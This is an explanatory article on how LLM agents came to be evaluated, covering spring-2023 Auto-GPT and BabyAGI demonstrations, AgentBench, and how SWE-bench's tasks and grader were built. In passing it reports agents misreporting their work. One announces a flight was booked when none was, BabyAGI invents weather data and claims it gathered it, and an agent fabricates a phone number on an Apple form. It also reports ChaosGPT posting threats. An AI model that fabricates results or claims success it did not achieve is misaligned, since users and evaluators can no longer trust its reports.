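# From demonstrations to benchmarks: how LLM agents came to be evaluated with SWE-bench and GAIA, and what those tests measure

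## What a demonstration of an agent shows, and what a benchmark adds

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again, until it stops. Agents reached a wide public in spring 2023, mostly through videos and posts that showed them succeeding at a task. By the end of that year, two groups of researchers had released SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and GAIA, a set of everyday research questions, both graded automatically. From 2024 on, developers increasingly compared agents by their scores on such benchmarks. The scores had problems too, and in July 2026 the AI company OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench.

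### The parts of an agent and the parts of a test

A language model alone can only produce text, so it can't book the cheapest direct flight from Oslo to Rome on a given Friday. For that it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies the instructions, the tools (here a browser or a connection to the airline's booking system), some memory and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. Model and scaffold together make the agent, so the same model in another scaffold is a different agent and may do much better or worse.

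A demonstration is a published example of an agent at work, chosen by the person who publishes it. For example, an agent's owner might post a video of it booking a flight. A benchmark takes more work. Someone writes, say, 200 booking tasks and a rule for what counts as success, and every agent attempts the same 200. The evaluation harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent on it and applies the rule. The grader is the part of the harness that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

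Graders need some care because an agent can report success without having achieved it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent that ends its work with the message "Your flight has been booked". The guide counts only whether a reservation exists in the airline's database as the outcome. Someone watching a filmed demonstration may see only the message.

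### What one chosen success shows

Suppose the agent books the right flight in 10% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It fails 20 times in a row with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. So an owner who tries 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one success to film. The same sum for other agents and other amounts of patience:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
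|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The viewer does not know which column applies. If the owner made 20 attempts, the 10% agent is almost as likely as the 90% agent to have produced a good film (88% against practically 100%), so the film should hardly change anyone's opinion about which agent they are watching. If the owner had promised beforehand to publish the first attempt whatever happened, a success would be nine times as likely from the better agent, even though the film could be identical.

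Real systems show the same effect, though less neatly because problems vary in difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 small programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem. Given 100 attempts per problem, it solved 70.2% at least once. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. But for three problems printed in the paper, the chance of success on a single attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time. Someone who makes a demonstration usually picks the problem as well as the attempt.

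In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report that one of their agents solved 34.4% of 500 software repair tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. Researchers write the at-least-once figure as pass@k, for k attempts, and the every-time figure as pass^k. A demonstration is evidence about pass@k, while a customer who books flights every week cares more about pass^k. Results can also vary widely on routine office work. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

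### What demonstrations are good for

A demonstration still has value. If the success is real and no human did the hard part, it proves that the agent can do the task at least sometimes, because selection can't produce a success from an agent whose success rate is zero. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for small, closely watched trials on this basis in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They reason that what an agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, so a single success gives institutions some warning. They also concede that where the underlying success rate is low, people can learn little about a typical attempt from a one-off success.

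In their own trial, for example, they had an agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold named OpenClaw) build a simple breathing-exercise app and take it through Apple's review into the App Store. Building and submitting the app took about 45 minutes and cost $25. The wait for Apple lasted ten days, and the agent's repeated checks on the review cost roughly $975 more. A thousand dollars is cheap for a finding of this kind, but a benchmark of 500 such tasks would cost half a million dollars for one pass by one agent. Long and messy tasks therefore tend to appear in demonstrations well before anyone can afford to put them in a benchmark.

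During the trial, the agent also invented a phone number that Apple's form required instead of asking for a real one, although it had asked for help with login details earlier in the run. Apple approved the app anyway. A test that checked only whether the app was published would count the attempt as a success and miss both the invented number and the app's sound switch, which does nothing.

(One can read logs of benchmark runs just as closely. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, urge exactly that, and several benchmarks now publish theirs. So the credit here belongs to close reading, which is simply more practical with one run than with thousands.)

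This trial was also far better documented than a clip on social media. Kapoor and colleagues set the criterion for success, counted the five times a human stepped in, attributed one of them to a failing of the agent, and released the logs. Without such records, a viewer cannot tell how much of the work the agent did.

### What a benchmark adds

A benchmark specifies conditions that a demonstration video leaves open. Every agent gets the same tasks, the number of attempts is known, and the rule for success is written down before the agent starts. Failures count as much as successes. These conditions make it possible to compare two agents, or this year's agent with last year's, whereas Kapoor and colleagues admit that trials like theirs cannot cleanly rank models.

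The score is still an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool of similar tasks. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives the usual 95% interval for the agent's rate over the whole pool. Take p = 0.5, where the error is largest. With 500 tasks the standard error is √(0.25/500), about 2.2 percentage points, so a score of 50% is compatible with anything from about 46% to 54%. With 165 tasks, roughly the size of GAIA's public portion, it is about 3.9 points and the interval runs from 42% to 58%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

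Testing agents on the same tasks makes smaller differences between them detectable. If two agents each score about 50% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.2 points (the square root of 2.2² + 2.2²), and the gap has to exceed about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If both attempt the same 500, Miller recommends subtracting their results task by task, which cancels out shared difficulty, since the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points, and a gap of about 4.4 points is enough.

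Many published leads are smaller than that. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the model's deliberate randomness to zero did not eliminate the variation. For the agent with the 34.4% average, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Miller's formula gives a larger figure for the same agent, 2.1 points, because it also accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the set. The common practice is still to run each task only once, and Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that an announced improvement of two or three points measured this way may be only noise.

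### A score can be repeatable and wrong

A score is reproducible if someone else who runs the same system on the same tasks gets the same score, within chance. It is valid if it reflects the ability people take it to measure. If the grader for the flight errand checks only whether some reservation exists in the customer's name, an agent that always books the wrong Friday will score 100% every time the test is run. That score is reproducible, but it isn't a valid measure of whether the agent can book the right flight.

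Benchmarks can also score an agent too low. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. The written rule counted this as a failure. The same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. The grader had been rejecting "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…", and some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The 53-point gap is far larger than any error in the statistics above, and more tasks of the same kind would not have reduced it.

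Kirgis and colleagues distinguish internal from external validity. Internal validity is the extent to which a score reflects ability, and shortcuts, faulty graders and missing tools can weaken it. External validity is the extent to which ability on the test translates into usefulness outside it. A booking agent may deserve its high score in a simulated airline and still get stuck on a real website at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. A demonstration on the live web can provide evidence of external validity that a sealed test environment can't, but it is hard to repeat.

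### Two complaints in 2023

Agent demonstrations drew public criticism from the start. A journalist at Tom's Hardware who tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, the two leading agent programs of that spring, could not find a practical use in which either did a good job. Dan Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the venture capital firm Sequoia, liked the Auto-GPT demonstrations but called them "cherry-picked". In August, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, noted the public excitement over these programs, complained that no systematic and standard benchmark for agents existed, and offered one with eight environments, including a command line and a web shop.

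A separate complaint concerned the existing tests for language models. The usual programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex. Each problem describes one short function, such as one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions in a list, and the grader runs the model's code against an average of 7.7 unit tests. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), tested general knowledge with 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

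OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave GPT-4's score on MMLU as 86.4%, close to the estimated expert score. GPT-4 had more room to improve on HumanEval, where it scored 67.0%. *Reflexion* (2023) soon raised that to 91.0% by having GPT-4 test its own code and try again, and a table in *ChatGLM* (2024) puts the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo model at 83.7% without such help. A test is usually called "saturated" when the leading systems score too high to be told apart. MMLU had reached that point by spring 2023, and HumanEval reached it somewhat later.

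A model could do very well on both tests and still be very bad at an agent's task, such as booking a flight. Answering a multiple-choice question involves no action, and writing a ten-line function from a complete description does not require a model to search for anything, open a file it has not seen, or notice that its last step went wrong.

SWE-bench and GAIA grew mainly out of complaints about existing exams for language models. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) begins by noting that existing benchmarks are saturated, and objects that HumanEval's problems are self-contained and take only a few lines of code. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that MMLU is nearly solved, and adds that a model can reach the right option on a multiple-choice question by wrong reasoning. Although one of GAIA's six authors listed AutoGPT as his affiliation, the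 paper's opening argument is about exams that had become too easy, not about demonstration videos. The first systems that Jimenez and colleagues tested on SWE-bench were plain language models rather than agents. They received some files and wrote a code change in one go.

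## Auto-GPT and the agent demonstrations of spring 2023

Two small programs set off the agent demonstrations of 2023. On 28 March Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, posted on Twitter about a system soon named BabyAGI. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both men wrote scaffolds for an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then about two weeks old.

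### How the two loops worked

Nakajima, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, modelled his program on his own working day. He starts with the first item on his list, adds tasks as they come up and re-sorts the list at night. BabyAGI does the same in 105 lines of code. The user supplies an objective and a first task, and the program repeats four steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model, together with the objective and related results from earlier tasks.
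2. It stores the model's answer in a database.
3. It asks the model to propose new tasks in the light of that answer.
4. It asks the model to put the whole list in order of priority.

No step checks whether the objective has been reached, and none does anything outside the model. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, notes that Nakajima's original version did not act on its own answers, though other developers soon added tools.

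LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, part of the documentation for a popular library of scaffold code, introduces BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks", and its worked example illustrates the problem. The objective is a weather report for San Francisco, but the program has no connection to any weather service, so the model makes up its forecasts. For the second task, it replies that it has gathered the data and that temperatures will run from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. For the third, it gives a range of 60 to 70. The run stops at its preset limit of three rounds without producing a report. By then the to-do list has grown from one item to nine, with publication of the report last.

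Auto-GPT had tools to search the web, read and write files, run code and generate images. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and at every step GPT-4 had to fill in the same headings: thoughts, reasoning, plan, criticism and next command. Xiao (2023) prints one such step in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, a post on the blog of the software company Jina AI, from an agent building a to-do-list website with VueJS, a programming framework. The reasoning is that the agent should start from the newest version, the plan is to check for updates, the criticism is "None", and the command is a Google search for the latest release. The user then types "y" to approve the command, or approves several steps in advance. The software runs the search, stores the result and includes it in the next request to the model.

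Auto-GPT used a vector database for longer-term memory. The database stores each text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content, and returns the entries closest to what the agent is working on.

### The posts that circulated

On 2 April, Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) listed Auto-GPT with 2,104 GitHub stars, 1,509 of them added that day. By 15 April, Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) listed it with 67,717, more than Twitter's newly published recommendation code had. The count passed 100,000 within weeks. Users can star a project with one click to bookmark it, so these counts measure curiosity rather than how many people got the program to do something useful.

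On 1 April Richards announced, in a post that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, that Auto-GPT could now write and run its own Python scripts, which he said allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The program could rewrite scripts that failed, but GPT-4 itself did not change.

Six days later the developer Sully Omar posted that he had asked Auto-GPT for a website and got one in under three minutes, "All by itself". He listed the programming tools the agent used, but did not say what the site had to do or how many attempts came before. A New Atlas reporter reprinted the post in *The insane promise* and complained that the "whole website" in such posts was usually a contact form with a font and a coloured background.

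Joshua Browder described a more ambitious use of Auto-GPT in a post on 29 April. He had given it access to his bank account, credit report and email, and was $217.85 better off. Most of the money came from cancelled subscriptions and a complaint about in-flight Wi-Fi. The agent had also, apparently, negotiated with the cable company Comcast in a live chat until it got a $100 credit and 20% off, and a dozen other disputes were still open. Browder runs DoNotPay, a company that automates consumer complaints, and he disclosed that the agent worked through a DoNotPay product. Readers could not tell how much of the work that product did. The New Atlas reporter suspected that it did most of it, and doubted that Auto-GPT could do the same as downloaded.

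The most convincing of these stories, and the smallest, is about Varun Mayya, who asked the agent to build some software. The agent found that his computer lacked Node.js, which it needed, so it searched the web, found a tutorial and installed it. SiliconANGLE's *How Auto-GPT will revolutionize AI chatbots as we know them* (2023) ends its account with the installation, so the story is evidence that the agent got past one obstacle, but not that it built a working app.

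### What happened when people tried it

The New Atlas reporter gave Auto-GPT four jobs about a month after its release and had yet to see it finish any job. The best result came from a request for easy campfire songs. The agent picked five, swapped one for another without mentioning it, and saved lyrics and chords in an odd assortment of files. It then started again and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything, until the reporter stopped it. An agent for birthday cards worked for ten minutes and returned the text it had been given plus three short bullet points. An agent assigned to look for news stories got stuck repeating Google searches almost immediately, and one set up as a social media manager produced a bland strategy document before it also began to loop.

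Other users had the same trouble. Xiao cites tweets about agents that were still looping after a whole night. Omar, who had succeeded with his website, told Fast Company that an agent he had set to research waterproof shoes got sidetracked by shoelaces, and that such agents cannot tell when they have already done something. The design of the memory may be partly responsible, because a vector database returns texts similar to the current one but does not record which subtasks are finished. Xiao also complained that a finished job left nothing reusable, so someone who had paid for a Christmas recipe would pay full price again for a Thanksgiving one.

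That price attracted a lot of attention, because every step was a paid request to OpenAI. Xiao assumed that each step used all 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the standard GPT-4 could handle at once, 6,400 of them in the request and 1,600 in the answer. At the rates of the time, a step then cost

6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288

and a task of 50 steps cost $14.40. This is really a worst case. The campfire songs took 94 requests and cost about 45 cents, or half a cent per request, a sixtieth of Xiao's figure. Short runs under supervision were cheap. Long requests in an unattended loop were not, and Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these programs.

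### "Sort of fake"?

In an online forum that spring, people discussed why the demonstrations looked "sort of fake". One participant asked whether "fake" meant that they exaggerated the agents' chances of succeeding at anything difficult. The participant's example was ChaosGPT, an Auto-GPT agent that looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter after its user instructed it to destroy humanity. The participant thought it talked like a dangerous agent but had effectively no chance of success, and compared reactions to it with those of the 1895 audience who supposedly fled from a film of an approaching train, though future agents, unlike the filmed train, might not stay harmless.

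The demonstrations seem to have misled viewers without anyone having to stage them. The agents described their plans fluently at every step, and the plans were often good, so a viewer could easily mistake a sensible plan for a sensible result. People could also publish only the attempts that worked, so even honest posts would be misleading.

The defenders mostly conceded the failures and argued about time. Omar pointed out that the tools were nine days old. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, asked what the program had accomplished and answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", before allowing that some users liked it for market research. He noticed how few people were boasting about results, and that the favourable reports concerned things GPT-4 or Bing could do anyway. Yet he expected rapid progress, since the obvious repairs to memory, focus and looping had hardly been tried, and he thought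 it safer for the world to meet weak agents early than strong ones all at once. (The developers made no great claims for reliability either. The 2023 front page of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, named for Richards's company, calls the program experimental and warns that its development version may often be broken.)

Agents have improved, as forecast. In 2023, though, users could not tell from the videos whether May's Auto-GPT was better than April's, because each new video showed a different task. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that what would matter from then on was what agents were suited for and "how robust they actually are". Assessing either requires counting how often agents fail.

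### The first measurements

In June Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, supplied one. They put an Auto-GPT-style agent into two existing simulations and changed only the model inside it. WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. The agent gets a request such as a folding storage box in faux leather, 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres, and succeeds only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match. ALFWorld is a household described in text, with errands such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran smaller models trained specifically for each simulation by imitation of example solutions. The share of tasks solved was:

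| System | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy the first search result | 6% | – |
| Specially trained model | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna (an open model) | 0% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 and suggestions from the trained model | 32% | 51.5% |

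In the shop, GPT-4 outscored the trained model by less than one task in 50, too small a difference to count as a lead. Yang and colleagues had used only the first 50 requests to save money. The household result is much firmer. GPT-4 completed 65 errands and the trained model 41, a gap of about three standard errors, even though GPT-4 was allowed fewer steps. The model also mattered a great deal, since the same scaffold completed only 10 errands with GPT-3.5.

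In their tests with GPT-4, the agent bought something in 68% of the shopping tasks (34 purchases), and 35% of those purchases (12) were right. Any of the 12 would have made a good demonstration video, but a user who let the agent shop with their credit card would have received the wrong goods about two times in three.

Yang and colleagues had to describe every available action to the agent and give one to three examples of each, because it did poorly on instructions alone. *AutoGen* (2023), the paper on a rival framework for building agents, reports similar difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the rules of MiniWoB++, a collection of small web-page exercises.

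AgentBench followed in August. Liu and colleagues tested 27 language models with the same simple scaffold, in which the model writes down a thought with each action. They did not test Auto-GPT or BabyAGI. The eight environments were a command line, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, ALFWorld, WebShop and a web-browsing test. They held out 1,091 of the 1,360 problems.

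Scores ran much higher in some environments than in others, so Liu and colleagues divided a model's score in each environment by the average of all 27 models there and took the mean of the eight ratios. A model that was average everywhere would get 1. GPT-4 got 4.01, Claude 2 got 2.49, GPT-3.5 got 2.32, and the best model with openly available weights got 0.96. This overall score ranks the models but doesn't measure how often they succeed. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household errands and 42% of the command-line tasks. Liu and colleagues took the 78% as a sign that GPT-4 was practically usable in that one setting, but still concluded that even GPT-4 was not a practically usable agent.

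GPT-4 had solved 48.5% of household errands inside Auto-GPT two months earlier. The two studies used different samples of errands, and probably different versions of the model, so the gap can't all be attributed to the scaffold. But it is too wide to be chance, and is a reason not to quote "GPT-4's score on ALFWorld" without describing the rest of the set-up.

AgentBench also found that, averaged over the models, 82.5% of attempts at the puzzles and 67.9% of attempts at the tasks using the store of facts ended because the agent ran out of turns or kept repeating itself. In the household tasks, 64.1% of attempts ended when the model chose an action that was not on the permitted list. In the database tasks, 53.3% ended when the model gave an answer in the wrong format, and the rules allowed no second try.

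These last figures partly support an objection that Mialon and colleagues raised in the GAIA paper that November. They argued that tests in closed environments risk measuring how well an assistant has learned particular interfaces rather than what it can do in the world. A model may know how to query a database and still fail because of its punctuation. The same worry applies to WebArena, a set of imitation websites released that July. But an agent's output also goes to software outside a benchmark, where punctuation errors matter just as much, and a closed environment stays the same from one test to the next while the live web changes. In GAIA, agents use the live web, but only to look things up. For tasks such as booking a meeting or posting a comment, which would amount to spam on real sites, Mialon and colleagues refer readers to closed environments like AgentBench.

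The Auto-GPT developer among GAIA's authors was Craig Swift, and Auto-GPT was itself one of the systems they tested.

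## SWE-bench: fixing real issues in real code repositories

SWE-bench came out in October 2023, a month before GAIA. Jimenez and colleagues, six researchers at Princeton and one at the University of Chicago, wanted tasks that were too hard for existing models but that a computer could still mark. These aims tend to conflict because hard, open-ended work usually needs a human judge. However, developers of well-maintained software projects regularly fix difficult faults and write small programs to check that the fixes work. SWE-bench gives models those faults to fix and uses the developers' programs to grade the results.

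### Issues, pull requests, patches and unit tests

Open-source projects commonly keep their code on GitHub in a repository, which stores every past version. An issue is a ticket in the repository that reports a bug or requests a feature. One SWE-bench task comes from an issue about Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A user complained that the options for making several charts share an axis accepted `True` and `False` but not 1 and 0, which Python programmers often use to mean the same thing.

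To fix an issue, a developer sends in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers review it and, if they are satisfied, merge it into the repository. The change itself is a patch, a text file that lists the lines to delete, marked with a minus sign, and the lines to add, marked with a plus. Two lines of the Matplotlib patch read:

```
- if isinstance(sharey, bool):
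+ if not isinstance(sharey, str):
```

The old line caught only `True` and `False`. The new one catches anything that isn't text, including 1 and 0.

Careful developers put a unit test in the same pull request. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code on chosen inputs and checks the result. In the Matplotlib task, one test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. Another 39 tests in the same file passed on both versions. SWE-bench uses tests like these as regression tests, to catch patches that fix one thing but break another.

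The model has to write a patch from the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It is not given the gold patch (the human developers' own solution) or the new tests. For the Matplotlib issue, Anthropic's model Claude 2 kept the old line and added 1 and 0 as accepted values. The gold patch is tidier, but both patches pass the tests, so both count as solutions.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

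Jimenez and colleagues built the tasks in three stages, automating almost all of the work. They started with the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and chose 12 popular repositories, since popular projects tend to be better maintained and have more tests. They then collected all 93,139 pull requests from those repositories.

The second stage kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, its text linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed at least one test file. That left 11,407 pull requests.

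In the third stage they ran each candidate's tests twice, first on the old code and then with the gold patch applied. A candidate survived if the software installed and ran without errors and at least one test went from fail to pass. They also discarded candidates whose tests called a function that the gold patch itself had introduced. Suppose a fix adds a helper function, and the new test calls that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, so an engineer who solved the problem perfectly would still fail the test. After this stage 2,294 tasks remained, about 2.5% of the original pull requests:

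| Repository | Pull requests collected | After the second stage | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (websites) | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy (algebra) | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn (machine learning) | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx (documentation) | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| Eight others | 44,207 | 4,816 | 642 |
| Total | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Django supplies 37% of the tasks, and Django and SymPy together supply more than half. This mix affects the overall score because success varied a lot between projects. When Claude 2 received the right files, it resolved 16% of the tasks from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, 6% of those from Django and 2% of those from SymPy. An agent that is good at Django will therefore look good on SWE-bench as a whole.

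A typical task is a small repair in a very large program, described in a paragraph or two. The average repository has about 438,000 lines of code in some 3,000 files, not counting tests. The average gold patch edits 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, but a few very large patches, one of them 5,888 lines long, raise that average. The median patch changes about 15 lines, usually in a single function. The median issue text is 140 words long.

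Programs did nearly all the selection, so Jimenez and colleagues could repeat it on newer pull requests or other repositories with little manual work. Automation also meant that nobody read the 2,294 issues to check whether each contained enough information for a fair test. Human reviewers first made such checks in 2024, for SWE-bench Verified.

### The scoring rule

To mark a patch, the harness restores the repository to its state before the human fix, installs it, adds the new tests and applies the model's patch. If the patch does not apply, the harness trims unnecessary lines from it, recalculates its line numbers and tries again. It then runs all the tests in the files that the developers' own test changes touched. A task counts as resolved only if

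1. the patch applies,
2. every fail-to-pass test passes, and
3. every regression test passes.

The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. There is no partial credit, and a test missing from the results counts as failed. The harness ignores tests that failed even with the gold patch. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

Claude 2's results give an idea of how much the strictness of this rule matters. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of its patches, all written with the right files in view, by which tests they passed:

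| Outcome | Patches |
|---|---|
| All fail-to-pass and all regression tests pass (resolved) | 110 |
| All fail-to-pass tests pass, but a regression test fails | 26 |
| Only some fail-to-pass tests pass | 35 |
| No fail-to-pass test passes, nothing else breaks | 471 |
| No fail-to-pass test passes, and a regression test fails | 436 |

Without regression tests, Claude 2 would have had 136 successes instead of 110, and nearly one in five of those 136 would have been a repair that broke something else. Partial credit would have changed little, because in 84% of cases the patch did not fix any of the things it was meant to fix.

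### One task from issue to verdict

The task sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713 comes from Sphinx, a program that turns comments in Python code into documentation. Its Napoleon extension formats the lists of a function's parameters, and the setting `napoleon_use_param` switches between two layouts. The issue reports that the "Other Parameters" section is not formatted properly when the setting is on. The issue is unusually helpful because it includes the code probably at fault, examples that reproduce the problem, and the software versions.

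SWE-Llama, a model Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, received the issue, the full contents of the files that the gold patch edited, and an example of a correctly written patch. The input totaled 1,558 lines, or 20,882 tokens.

The model found the right file and function, but changed the code so that "Other Parameters" always gets the layout meant for when the setting is on. The gold patch checks the setting before choosing the layout, as a neighbouring function for ordinary parameters already did. The model's change therefore fixed the output with the setting on but broke it with the setting off.

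The model's patch applied, and the harness ran the tests. One of them, `test_parameters_with_class_reference`, generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. The texts did not match, so the verdict was "unresolved" and the model scored zero for the task. A reader who looked only at the example in the issue could easily have thought the patch worked. The setting was visible in the same file, where the neighbouring function shows how to check it.

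### The results of 2023

The first models to take the test were not agents and could neither search the repository nor run code. A repository of 438,000 lines is far too long for a model's input, so something had to choose the files for them. Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query was the issue text. For comparison, they also ran an "oracle" condition, in which the model received exactly the files that the gold patch edits, and a trimmed version of it that hid everything in those files further than 15 lines from the human edit. The resolve rates were:

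| Model | Files chosen by BM25 | Right files | Right files, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 5.93% |
| GPT-4 | 0%* | 1.74%* | 3.40% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.52% | 1.09% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 3.97% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus (added later) | 3.79% | – | 9.39% |

The starred figures come from a random quarter of the tasks, because running GPT-4 on all of them cost too much. Claude 3 Opus appears only in a later version of the paper, whose text still names Claude 2 as the best model. Claude 2 solved 45 of the 2,294 tasks, or 1.96%.

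With room for 13,000 tokens of code, BM25 found none of the files that needed editing in about 65% of tasks, which severely handicapped the models. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens increased the share of tasks with every necessary file in view from 26% to 46%, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models were bad at locating the relevant lines among the extra code.

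That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 2 still failed 94% of the time in the trimmed condition, which practically showed it where to edit. Most of its trouble was with the repair itself. It also couldn't test a fix and correct it if it failed, and Jimenez and colleagues suggested that letting models run the existing tests would help.

Some failures had more to do with the format of the patches than with their content. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches in the BM25 condition applied to the code, and almost a third of those applied only after the harness had repaired their format. Without these repairs, the model's score would have been lower. Asking for complete rewritten files instead of patches did not help. When Claude 2 was given the right files, it resolved 2.2% of issues by rewriting them in full, compared with 4.8% by writing patches.

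SWE-Llama's score dropped from 3.97% to 0.70% for a different reason. Jimenez and colleagues had collected about 19,000 pull requests from 37 other repositories and trained the model on the roughly 10,000 that were short enough. The training input always contained only the files that needed editing, so the model learned to edit every file it was given, and it did worse when BM25 supplied files that needed no change. When both models were given the right files, Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama resolved, or about 38 of 91. Together they resolved around 163 tasks, about 50% more than Claude 2 alone, so their scores did not come from the same small set of easy tasks.

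Scores rose quickly once models could act in a loop. SWE-agent, which SWE-bench's developers released in April 2024, resolved 12.47% of the benchmark's tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading agent resolved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a later 500-task subset.

### Had the models seen the answers?

Every SWE-bench task comes from a public repository, and the gold patch has been on the web since the day of the pull request. A model might have read the repaired code in training and simply reproduce it. To look for this kind of contamination, Jimenez and colleagues split the tasks into those from before 2023 and those from 2023 onwards. If models were remembering answers, they should do better on the older tasks, which had had more time to get into training data. In the condition with the right files, the results were:

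| Model | Before 2023 | 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4.87% | 4.23% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.49% | 0.77% |
| GPT-4 (a quarter of the tasks) | 1.96% | 0% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 2.95% | 3.46% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 3.98% | 3.85% |

Apart from GPT-4, the models did about equally well on tasks from before and after the dividing date, and a year-by-year breakdown showed no steady trend. Jimenez and colleagues found this largely promising because it suggested that models were unlikely to be "cheating" by writing out a newer version of the repository from memory.

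GPT-4 resolved none of the 61 tasks from 2023 in its sample, but this could be chance rather than a sign that it had seen answers to older tasks in training. At a true rate of 1.96%, it would resolve none of 61 tasks about 30% of the time (0.9804^61). OpenAI also says most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, and four of the ten tasks that GPT-4 resolved date from 2022, so it can't have learned many of those answers in training.

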